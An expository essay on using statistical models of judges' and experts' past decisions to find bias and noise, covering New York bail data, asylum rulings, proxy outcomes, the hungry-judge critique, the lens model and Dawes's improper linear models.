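# Using models of human decisions to find and correct bias, and the risks of automating the correction

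## What it means to model a decision-maker

Modelling a decision-maker means training a statistical model on records of past decisions so that it can predict, from the facts of a new case, what a judge, doctor or manager would decide. Courts, hospitals, police forces and companies keep such records, sometimes covering hundreds of thousands of decisions. The decision-maker is the person whose decisions the model predicts, and the decision subject is the person they are about, such as a defendant or patient. One use of the method is to find mistakes. A single bad decision is hard to tell from bad luck, but if judges repeatedly misjudge the same kind of defendant, the pattern should show in the records, and a court that knows about it can try to correct it.

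### Two models

The work needs two models that are easy to confuse. A decision model predicts what the decision-maker will decide, and an outcome model predicts what will happen to the decision subject afterwards. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained one of each on bail cases from New York City. Their outcome model used a defendant's age, charge and criminal record to estimate the probability that he would fail to appear in court if released. Their decision model used the same facts to estimate the probability that a judge would release him. The two models are not interchangeable, because a decision model learns judges' mistakes along with their good sense. Even a perfect one would show only what judges do, not whether they are right.

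Suppose police arrest a 23-year-old man for stealing a phone, and he has missed two court dates before. The decision model predicts an 80% chance that a judge will release him, about the same as for defendants whose risk of missing court is one in ten. The outcome model estimates his risk at one in two. The models measure different things, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless, but it looks odd that judges treat him like defendants with a fifth of his risk. Based on these estimates, the judges seem to be overlooking the two missed dates.

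A gap between a model of a judge's decisions and a model of defendants' outcomes is a reason to look for error, but it does not establish one. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who has missed two court dates and whom the outcome model rates as high risk. She may have heard that he was in hospital on both dates, and may have seen a sister in the courtroom who promised to bring him back. Or she may have put his risk at one in two herself and released him anyway, because she thinks jail is a heavy thing to impose on someone who has not been convicted. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe both obstacles in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*: the analyst does not know what the judge wants, or everything she knows. The outcome model also learned only from defendants whom judges released, a problem researchers call selective labels, because no one can observe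 whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

### Bias and noise

If the judges are wrong, it matters whether the error is bias or noise. Bias is error in the same direction across similar cases. It includes prejudice against a group, which is what the word suggests in ordinary speech, but also a judge's tendency to overrate the risk of everyone charged with theft. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, as when two judges would treat the same defendant differently, or one judge is stricter on Mondays.

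In a hypothetical example, four defendants have identical records, and 20% of people with such records miss their court date. Three judges each estimate this risk for all four defendants.

| Judge | Estimates for the four defendants (%) | Average error | Spread around the judge's own average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 35, 35, 35 | +15 | 0 | 225 |
| B | 5, 35, 5, 35 | 0 | 15 | 225 |
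| C | 20, 50, 20, 50 | +15 | 15 | 450 |

Judge A has only bias, Judge B has only noise, and Judge C has both. The last column is the average of the squared errors, which always equals the square of the average error plus the square of the spread (here the standard deviation). By that measure, A and B do equally badly.

Bias and noise need different remedies, though. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to a team of shooters whose shots all land in the same wrong place, so an onlooker could predict where the next one will land. A model can learn this kind of error. Taking 15 points off every estimate corrects Judge A completely. The same adjustment removes Judge C's bias but leaves C as noisy as Judge B, whom no fixed adjustment helps.

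All this is harder to see in court records, which contain judges' decisions but not their risk estimates. Suppose all three judges jail anyone whose risk they estimate at 30% or more. An accurate judge with the same threshold would release all four defendants. Judge A jails all four. Judges B and C both jail the second and fourth, so their records are identical, although only one of them overestimates risk on average.

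Judges can disagree widely in practice. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 21 magistrates who decide bail in Harris County, Texas, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* They matched cases that looked similar in the court data and found that the same magistrate gave similar cases the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

### Private information

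Some of that disagreement may not be noise, since two cases that match in a database can differ in the courtroom. Private information is what the decision-maker saw but the records do not hold. Kleinberg and colleagues write *x* for the recorded facts and *z* for everything else that reaches the judge. The outcome model computes a risk *m*(*x*). The judge forms her own estimate *h*(*x*, *z*), and they assume she releases the defendant if it falls below her personal threshold. If *z* consists of things like the hospital stay, she may well do better than a model that has seen far more cases than she has. But *z* also includes the defendant's clothes and the judge's mood. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, makes the same distinction between unrecorded information that is relevant to the prediction and irrelevant signals that judges pick up anyway. Nobody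 can tell from a single decision which of the two influenced the judge.

The Texas study gives some idea of what *z* contains. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues collected all the simple decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the magistrate's rulings about equally well. They then picked out the rulings that every tree got wrong, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. For a sample of these rulings, the team read the hearing records and the forms on which police set out their grounds for the arrest. Every misprediction in the sample traced back to a data-entry or form error, charges from outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database had no column for.

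So the judging looked erratic, at least in that sample, because of a problem with the data. The paperwork shows that the magistrates had information the model lacked, but it doesn't show whether they used that information well, so it can't establish that their rulings were right.

### Bail in New York City

Much of this research uses one set of records from New York City's bail courts. Soon after an arrest, the defendant appears before a judge at an arraignment. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) reports that this hearing usually lasts a few minutes. The judge typically has the current charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist from a local non-profit. She can release the defendant on a promise to return, set an amount of bail, order supervised release, or refuse bail. She does not decide guilt or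 punishment at this stage. Researchers usually reduce her options to two, release or detention, and count a defendant who cannot pay the bail as detained.

In the years the records cover, a New York judge was supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear. Most other states also let judges weigh danger to the public. The Center on the Administration of Criminal Law's *Preventive Detention in New York* (2017) traces the difference to a dispute in the late 1960s. A state commission rewriting the code of criminal procedure proposed letting judges consider whether a defendant would be a danger to society. It argued mainly that the law should be candid about what judges already did by setting bail too high to pay. Opponents replied that the practice was illegal and would fall on the poor and on people of colour. One of them, Harry Subin of the Vera Institute of Justice,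 added that no one could predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. The commission dropped the clause in 1969 because it feared losing the whole reform. The law passed in 1970 required judges to consider factors such as employment, family ties, criminal record and past appearances in court.

A single legal aim makes a model easier to build because there is only one outcome to predict. But if judges were quietly jailing people they thought dangerous in 1968, as the commission argued, some may still have been doing so in 2010. An analyst who looks only at missed court dates would mistake those decisions for bad predictions.

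New York has since changed its bail rules, overhauling them in 2019 and amending them three times in the next four years. Ensuring return to court remained the only purpose of bail, but in *‘A Confusing Mess’*, the Bronx judge Jeffrey Zimmerman complained in July 2023 that judges now also had to consider factors such as past gun use, which look much more like signs of danger than of flight risk. Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far findings from the older cases apply under the new rules.

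The older cases run from November 2008 to November 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues started with all 1,460,462 arrests in that period and removed those in which no judge had to choose between release and jail. In 272,381 of these, the police had issued a ticket with a court date. Another 295,314 cases ended at the arraignment, and in 131,731 the court adjourned the case with a view to dismissing it. After they also removed some duplicates, 758,027 cases remained. Kleinberg and colleagues call these defendants, but a person arrested twice counts twice. Arnold and colleagues narrowed the same records further, to 595,186 cases involving 367,434 people.

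Each case record includes the defendant's age, race and gender, the most serious charge, the criminal record and any earlier failures to appear. It also shows whether the defendant was released before trial, whether he then missed court or was rearrested, and an anonymous code for the judge. The records don't cover employment, which was an item on the judge's checklist, or how the defendant behaved at the hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside about a quarter of the cases for a final test and worked with the other 554,689. In their sample, 73.6% of defendants were released before trial, and 15.2% of those failed to appear.

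The code for the judge is very useful because of how the courts assign cases. In each of the city's five county courthouses, according to Arnold and colleagues, a supervising judge draws up a rotating schedule of day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads incoming defendants evenly over the open courtrooms. Most defendants appear shortly after their arrest, so police and lawyers have little chance to steer a case towards a judge they like. Among the people who came through one courtroom on, say, the Wednesday night shifts of January 2012, which judge each of them got was close to chance, even though there is no lottery and judges can ask for particular days. This is called as-good-as-random assignment, meaning that chance, here through a court rota, settles who decides a case.

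Lenient and strict judges on the same shifts therefore see much the same mix of people, including traits that no one records, so differences in their release rates come from the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, while the release rate for the strictest fifth was 22.3 percentage points lower.

Arnold and colleagues checked the rota by asking whether a defendant's recorded traits predicted how lenient a judge he got. Most of the links were tiny. For white defendants, a pattern as strong as the one they found would turn up by chance about three times in ten. For Black defendants it would turn up one time in ten, which narrowly passes the usual test. This kind of check can't cover unrecorded facts, so the case that those are also unrelated to the judge's leniency rests on how the rota works.

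### From Meehl to the present method

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime after parole. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. By the 1970s psychologists were also building models of the expert judges themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues call the early comparisons visionary but find the strength of their evidence hard to judge. The studies largely ignored selective labels (research on hiring, for example, looked only at the people who got the job), and some of them faulted experts on one goal when the experts were pursuing several.

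Because of those faults, training the models is the smaller part of the job. An analyst first has to define what counts as a mistake, then train the two models and compare decisions with outcomes, many of which are missing. If the decisions still look wrong, the analyst has to rule out that the decision-makers had other aims or knew something the records lack before asking whether the errors fall harder on one group or scoring a particular judge. The next step is to introduce a correction, perhaps a warning or a recommendation on the judge's screen, and test whether decisions improve. If the court then lets the correction run automatically, it has to watch for new errors caused by the automation and work out what it owes the people it uses the model to judge.

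## Choosing the standard by which a decision is called mistaken

Suppose a judge releases a 23-year-old accused of stealing a phone, he returns to court on the right day, and most of her colleagues would have released him too. She made no mistake judged by the outcome or by agreement with her peers. But if she jailed a man in an almost identical case the day before, she was inconsistent, and if she released this one because she had just jailed several people in a row, an irrelevant factor decided the case. There is no known correct decision to compare hers with that would settle whether she made a mistake.

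An analyst has to choose among these standards before training anything, because the models can only measure departures from the standard she picks.

### The later outcome

For bail in New York, the later outcome is the natural standard, since the law made return to court the judge's concern. Outcomes can show that judges misjudge a group, such as defendants with two missed court dates, but a single outcome is little evidence of whether that decision was a mistake. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 10% risk of missing court, on average one of them will, and releasing him was no more a mistake than releasing the other nine. The standard also can't be applied to defendants the judge jailed.

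A less obvious danger is that the recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the one people care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software, which did not use race, predicted medical costs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the extra-care programme.

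The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, because they had less access to care. The team then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

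Suppose the hospital had used these scores to audit its doctors. A doctor who recommended a very ill Black patient with a modest score would have looked mistaken, and correcting her would have made the hospital's choices worse. Comparing the scores with costs could not have revealed the problem, which appeared when the researchers checked the scores against diagnoses and laboratory results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that a bad proxy is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

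Arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime because it depends on what the police do as well as what the suspect did. Adding facts to a model may not correct for this, and Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that it can worsen the model's predictions of the true outcome. They advise leaving out a fact if it goes up with arrest but down with crime, or the reverse, when the other facts are held fixed.

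Suppose that in one neighbourhood 10% of residents commit a crime in a given year and the police arrest 60% of them, while in a second 20% do and the police arrest 20% of them. The arrest rates are 6% and 4%, so a model that includes the neighbourhood ranks residents of the first as riskier, although residents of the second offend twice as often. A model without the neighbourhood would at least treat them alike. But nobody can apply this rule from arrest records alone, because it requires some knowledge of the crimes the police missed.

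Missed court dates are a better measure of what judges had to assess under New York's bail law, and the court itself records them. But a defendant who missed court because he overslept counts the same as one who fled the state.

### Agreement with peers

Comparing decision-makers with one another requires no data on outcomes, which makes it attractive in places like the US asylum courts, where judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) cites figures for the New York court over one four-year period. Two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three others in more than 80%. Because the court assigns cases at random, a judge from the first group and one from the second would disagree on at least 70 of every 100 cases if they heard the same ones.

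Something has plainly gone wrong there, but the comparison cannot show which judges are at fault. The average grant rate across the courts in the study was 29%, which makes the lenient judges look like the outliers. But that rate only measures what the judges decided, and the true share of applicants in danger could be higher or lower.

A made-up example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how unfair peer comparison can be to a good judge. Three judges decide whether defendants are liable for negligence. Out of every 1,000 defendants, 600 were negligent and 400 were careful.

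| Judge | Negligent defendants found liable | Careful defendants found liable | Share found liable | Share decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 59% | 95% |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 54% | 70% |
| 3 | 330 | 180 | 51% | 55% |

The three judges find liability at similar rates, so they would look much alike if only those rates were compared. A case-by-case audit by majority vote would be worse for the first judge. If all three heard the same cases and made their errors independently, she would disagree with both of the others in about 15% of cases and be right in 87% of those, but the audit would count every such disagreement as her mistake.

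Peer comparison also fails when a whole profession shares a bias, because then nobody stands out. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. According to slides from the National Academies, a model trained to predict patients' own pain reports from X-rays alone, instead of doctors' grades, explained much of the gap. Much of the extra pain therefore had a cause that was visible in the knee but missed by the grading system. Finding this required a measure from outside the profession, because comparing doctors who all used the same grades would not have revealed it.

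### Consistency with the decision-maker's own past

Comparing a judge's decisions only with her own earlier ones is a good way to find drift, or a habit of being harsher on Mondays, and it doesn't penalise her for being stricter than her colleagues. But it cannot find a steady bias, such as that of the hypothetical Judge A, who overestimated every defendant's risk by 15 points.

The standard can also count a judge's improvement as error. Chen and colleagues found that the previous case influenced asylum judges less as they gained experience, so a model trained on a judge's early years could flag some of her better later decisions.

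A judge may also depart from past decisions because circumstances have changed. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) describes a model of asylum rulings that was retrained each year on all earlier years. Its accuracy dropped in the mid-2000s, and 40% of the wrong predictions concerned applicants from Congo in one year at one city's court. A war in Congo had run from 1998 to 2003, so the judges may have been responding to events that the earlier cases did not reflect. When deviations cluster in one period or one type of case, it is worth asking what changed before blaming the decision-maker. The change may be in the law. New York's 2019 overhaul of its bail law, for example, gave every bail judge there a lawful reason to depart from her past decisions.

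### Factors that should not matter

If an applicant's chance of asylum depends on what happened to the previous applicant, the judge is making errors, even if nobody knows who deserved asylum. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 150,357 decisions by 357 asylum judges, who take cases in the order they arrive. Across all cases, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The gap grew to 3.3 points when they excluded judges who nearly always granted or nearly always refused applicants of a given nationality, and compared only similar cases on the same day. After two grants in a row, a judge was 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials.

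These shifts change few decisions. A judge who grants half of her cases, with a shift of 3.3 points, grants about 48.3% after a grant and 51.7% after a denial, so the previous case changes the result in fewer than 2 of every 100 decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that it changed 1.6% of the actual judges' decisions, but there is no way to tell which ones.

They found the same tendency in two other jobs. In an experiment in India, bank loan officers reviewed real applications in random order. When officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, regardless of how the loan turned out, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with middling approval rates, the gap was 23 points, and stronger rewards for accuracy reduced it to 5. Baseball umpires, who judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, were 0.9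 points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch one.

The team's preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end. Their data do not rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak. Either would be an error. But this standard only catches errors that vary with the irrelevant factor, so it would miss a judge who wrongly refused every applicant.

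### The hungry judges

The best-known study of an irrelevant factor has held up much less well. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges were mentally tired. Writers on AI and law often cite the result as a reason to introduce algorithms. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) criticises this habit at length.

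The conclusion holds only if the order of the cases had nothing to do with their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that the two were related. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and it usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, while prisoners with a lawyer won 35%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. As Chatziathanasiou points out, they did not say whether it got smaller.

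Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that favourable rulings could become less common before a break even if hunger had no effect on the judge. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated an unbiased judge who hears cases in random order but postpones any case that would run past the end of the session. With five minutes left, the judge can finish 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones, so the last rulings before a break are mostly refusals. The simulated drop in favourable rulings was comparable to the real one.

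This assumes that someone can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Glöckner still got a drop of roughly 15% without that assumption when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly.

Fatigue may well affect some decisions. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports on bank credit officers whose cases came from an electronic queue they could not rearrange. But in the asylum courts, Chen found judges more lenient before lunch, the opposite of the Israeli result. The parole data don't establish that hunger or tiredness caused a fall of close to 65 points.

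The legal scholar Holger Spamann tried to reproduce another such finding, a reported effect of hot weather on asylum rulings, with a larger sample and could not. There are many irrelevant factors to test, and an analyst who tests a hundred of them at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to pass by chance.

### Unpredictable cases

In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Daniel Chen proposes a way to look for bias without testing every factor separately. If a model has difficulty predicting a judge's decision, the facts may not give her a strong reason to decide either way. Chen calls this indifference and argues that biases can have more influence when a judge is indifferent.

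The umpire data offer some support, since umpires' tendency to make the opposite call from their previous one was ten to fifteen times stronger on pitches near the edge of the strike zone than on obvious ones. But the researchers knew from measurements which calls were close. A model can fail to predict a decision for reasons other than closeness, such as the errors and gaps in the Texas bail data.

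The asylum data also count against the proposal. Chen reports that a model using only the judge, the applicant's nationality and the date the case opened predicted 78% of rulings. Always guessing refusal would have been right about 65% of the time. The judges with middling grant rates were the hardest to predict. This is partly arithmetic, since always guessing refusal is 95% accurate for a judge who refuses 95% of applicants. The judges with middling rates also held more hearings per case than those who rarely granted asylum, which is hard to reconcile with indifference. Chen concludes that they were not simply flipping a coin.

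He also treats high predictability at the start of a case as a warning sign, because the judge may have made up her mind before hearing it. Together, the two warnings put almost every judge under suspicion. Low predictability is a reasonable way to choose which files to read, but a decision shouldn't count as mistaken just because it was hard to predict. A better test of the idea would check whether the previous decision, or some other chance factor, has more effect on the cases that a model predicts poorly.

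### An exact answer key

Baseball umpires' decisions are unusual because they can be checked against a correct answer. The rules define the strike zone, and a tracking system records where each pitch went to within a square centimetre. Chen and colleagues could therefore identify which calls were wrong and in which direction. Umpires were right 86.6% of the time overall, 99% on obvious pitches, and 60% on pitches near the edge of the zone. Comparing umpires with one another would have missed most of these errors, because their overall rates of calling strikes were almost identical.

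An answer key covers only the question the rules define, and few decisions that call for judgement have an answer key. Some apparent keys are partly opinion. In the loan experiment, a "bad" loan was one that had defaulted or one that a bank had originally turned down. Nobody knows whether the applicants who were turned down would have repaid, so an officer who approved one of them was marked wrong for disagreeing with another banker. To catch this, an analyst has to check where each answer came from.

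### What to settle in writing

A court can use more than one standard. For bail it might take missed court dates as the main one and use the previous decision as a separate check. But it should write down its choices before anyone opens the data, or the analyst can try several standards and keep whichever gives the most striking result. Even a well-meant choice can matter, as with the last 5% of parole cases. For a project on bail, the document should answer at least these questions:

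- What is the decision for, and which other aims does the law allow?
- Which recorded outcome represents that purpose? Does one missed date count, or only a failure to return within, say, a month?
- What second measure could show that the recorded outcome is a bad proxy?
- Which factors must not affect the decision, and why should anyone believe that they are unrelated to the merits of the cases?
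- Which judges count as peers, and what evidence from outside the group could show that they are all wrong?
- Which changes in the law or in the mix of defendants make a judge's older decisions a poor guide?
- How large must a pattern be, and over how many cases, before the court calls it a mistake?
- What result would persuade the court that its judges are not making one?

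## Building the models

Once a court has decided what counts as a mistake, the analyst can build the decision model and the outcome model. Both can use the same table, with a row for each case and a column for each recorded fact. The analyst trains the decision model on every row but the outcome model only on the rows for released defendants.

### Facts known at the time

The models should use only facts that the judge could have had at the hearing. This is easy to get wrong because court databases keep changing afterwards. If an analyst studies a 2010 hearing using a criminal record downloaded in 2014, the record may include arrests from the years in between. An outcome model that uses it will look remarkably accurate, and the judge will look careless. Some later information is harder to spot. If clerks enter phone numbers only for people who are released, a filled-in phone column reveals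 the decision. It helps to find out who enters the data in each column and when.

Kleinberg and colleagues gave their model about fifty facts per case. Age was the only demographic fact. They left out race and gender, although the records included both.

A model that will advise judges should exclude facts that ought not to matter, such as the result of the previous case. A model of judges' decisions can include them, because it can help the analyst find out whether they affect judges. She can train the model with and without such a fact and compare how well the two versions predict new decisions. If the version with the fact predicts better, the fact is related to the decisions, though the judges may have been responding to something correlated with it.

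### Splitting the records

A flexible model can memorise the cases it learns from, so the analyst has to test it on others. Kleinberg and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their working cases to training and kept the rest for testing. To choose how complex the model should be, they divided the training cases into five parts, trained models of varying complexity on four of them, and measured the error on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been left out once. They then trained the final model on all the training cases, using the level of complexity that had given the smallest error.

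A test set becomes less reliable the more it is reused, because a team that tries a hundred models on the same cases will probably find one that does well by luck. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore set aside a quarter of their cases at the start, including the last six months of data and the whole caseloads of some judges.

A random split can also mislead when the same people appear more than once. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using data that included defendants' mug shots. They put all of a person's arrests in the same set, so the model could not score well by recognising a face it had seen in training.

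They also held back the last six months, when judges detained 15% of defendants, down from about 23% before. A model trained on the earlier cases would tend to predict too many detentions in those months, and a random split would have hidden this. The recorded rearrest rate also fell, from about 25% to 4%, probably because many of the cases were too recent for many rearrests to have happened. Analysts should leave enough time after the last decision for the outcome to occur.

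### One model or many

A model trained on all judges' decisions predicts what a typical judge would do, so it is useful for finding mistakes that judges share. It is a poor guide to an individual judge, whose decisions may differ from its predictions only because she is stricter than average. A model trained only on her decisions avoids this problem but has far fewer cases to learn from. Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models only for judges with at least 5,000 cases.

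Simpler models need less data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) suggests that estimating weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact. With ten facts, that means 150 to 200 cases, which many judges would reach. Another option is to train a model on everyone's decisions and then adjust it with one person's.

### Checking calibration

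Researchers often report a model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases. For a model of detention, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen detained defendant has a higher predicted probability of detention than a randomly chosen released one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The New York outcome model, which ranks released defendants by their risk of missing court, had an AUC of 0.707.

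A model can rank cases well and still give the wrong probabilities, since halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of 1,000 defendants given an 80% chance of release, for example, judges should have released about 800. To check calibration, the analyst groups cases by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the actual rate. Calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gave every New York defendant a 73.6% chance of release would match the overall rate without distinguishing between defendants.

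Kleinberg and colleagues found that predicted and actual rates of missed court dates were close over most of the range. The model somewhat overestimated the risk at the top: the 1% of released defendants with the highest predicted risk had an average prediction of 62.6%, but 56.3% of them missed court. Repeating the check for each courthouse, year and group of defendants is worthwhile because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Predictions for jailed defendants can't be checked this way, because no one can observe whether they would have missed court if released.

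### The first models of experts

The simplest decision model takes the facts of a case as numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. By the 1960s psychologists had found that such linear models could predict many experts' judgements about as well as the experts agreed with themselves when they saw the same case twice. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a model of an expert might also be more accurate than the expert.

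Goldberg's data came from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the results with the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they imitated.

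The average correlation with the diagnosis rose only from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. But the models were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons when Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, so the gain did not depend on testing them on the cases used to build them.

### Why a model can beat the person it imitates

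The explanation is that a formula avoids people's inconsistency. The lens model equation, which comes from this research, shows when that advantage is enough.

Take a person's ratings and the true outcomes, and rescale both so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Then split each into two parts, the best weighted sum of the recorded facts and whatever is left over. Four numbers describe the result:

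- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the person's ratings and their weighted sum. It is often treated as a measure of consistency.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and their weighted sum, or how predictable the environment is.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- *C* is the correlation between the two leftovers. It is positive if the person knows something useful that the weights miss.

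The weighted sums have standard deviations of *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ, so their covariance is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ. The leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₛ²) and √(1 − *R*ₑ²). Regression leaves no correlation between a leftover and the recorded facts, so neither leftover is correlated with the other side's weighted sum. Adding the two remaining pieces gives the person's correlation with the outcome:

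*r*(person) = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The model of the person keeps only the weighted sum of the ratings. Its covariance with the outcome is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, *R*ₛ, gives

*r*(model) = *G* × *R*ₑ

The first term for the person is therefore the model's correlation multiplied by the person's consistency. Suppose the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.40 and the person's consistency is 0.7. If the person knows nothing useful beyond the weights, *C* is zero and the person's correlation is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28.

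Suppose the person does know something, and *R*ₑ is 0.5. The two square roots are about 0.866 and 0.714, and their product is 0.618. To make up the gap of 0.12, the person needs a *C* above 0.12 / 0.618, or about 0.19. With a *C* of 0.3, the person would reach about 0.47 and beat the model comfortably.

Goldberg's psychologists had an average consistency of 0.77 and an average *C* of 0.08. By the same arithmetic, they needed a *C* of about 0.13 to match their models. In one of the seven groups of patients, *C* averaged 0.19 and the psychologists outperformed their models, 0.20 to 0.13.

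The psychologists saw only the 11 scores, so their *C* could come only from using those scores in ways that a weighted sum cannot express. A bail judge's *C* also reflects her private information, such as the sister in the courtroom, so Goldberg's result does not show whether a model would beat her. A low *R*ₛ is not always a fault either, because a judge who follows a complicated rule perfectly will look inconsistent when a linear model is fitted to her decisions.

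Modelling a person removes noise but keeps bias. If a judge gives theft charges too much weight, so does her model. Because a constant error doesn't change a correlation, this comparison would miss a bias like that of the hypothetical Judge A. Still, removing noise can improve decisions a lot, and in New York the predicted judge did better than the real judges.

Averaging several people's judgments also removes noise. The average ratings of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical model of a single psychologist, and a model of those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every patient.

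### How much of the expert is in the model

Goldberg thought the models worked because they captured the experts' strategy without the lapses. Robyn Dawes had found the same pattern in 1971 among psychology students at the University of Oregon, and at first agreed with Goldberg's explanation. The admissions committee's average rating correlated only 0.19 with later faculty ratings of the students, though Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for this figure. A model of the committee reached 0.25.

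Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, then drew the size of each weight at random but kept its direction, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. They did this 10,000 times for each set of data. The table gives Dawes's figures for the average correlation with the outcome.

| Prediction | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
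|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and sometimes much better. Equal weights beat both every time. The experts contributed by knowing which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, while the exact weights mattered little. Dawes explains that if *X* and *Y* are unrelated, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80, so quite different weights produce similar rankings of people.

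A model can outperform a judge without reflecting how she thinks, so its weights are weak evidence of her priorities. A court should also compare any such model with a checklist that gives each fact equal weight. If the checklist performs as well, it is the better choice because it is cheaper and easier to explain.

Dawes knew of one published exception. In a 1976 experiment by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while models of the officers were right 72% of the time. Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, better than either the officers or the models.

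Researchers have since run many more of these studies. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. But Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) argue in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that earlier reviews did not correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, so the usual size of the advantage is less certain than the long history of this research suggests.

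### Trees and combinations of facts

A weighted sum gives two missed court dates the same weight whether the defendant is 19 or 60, while boosted trees can learn to weight them differently by age. The method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

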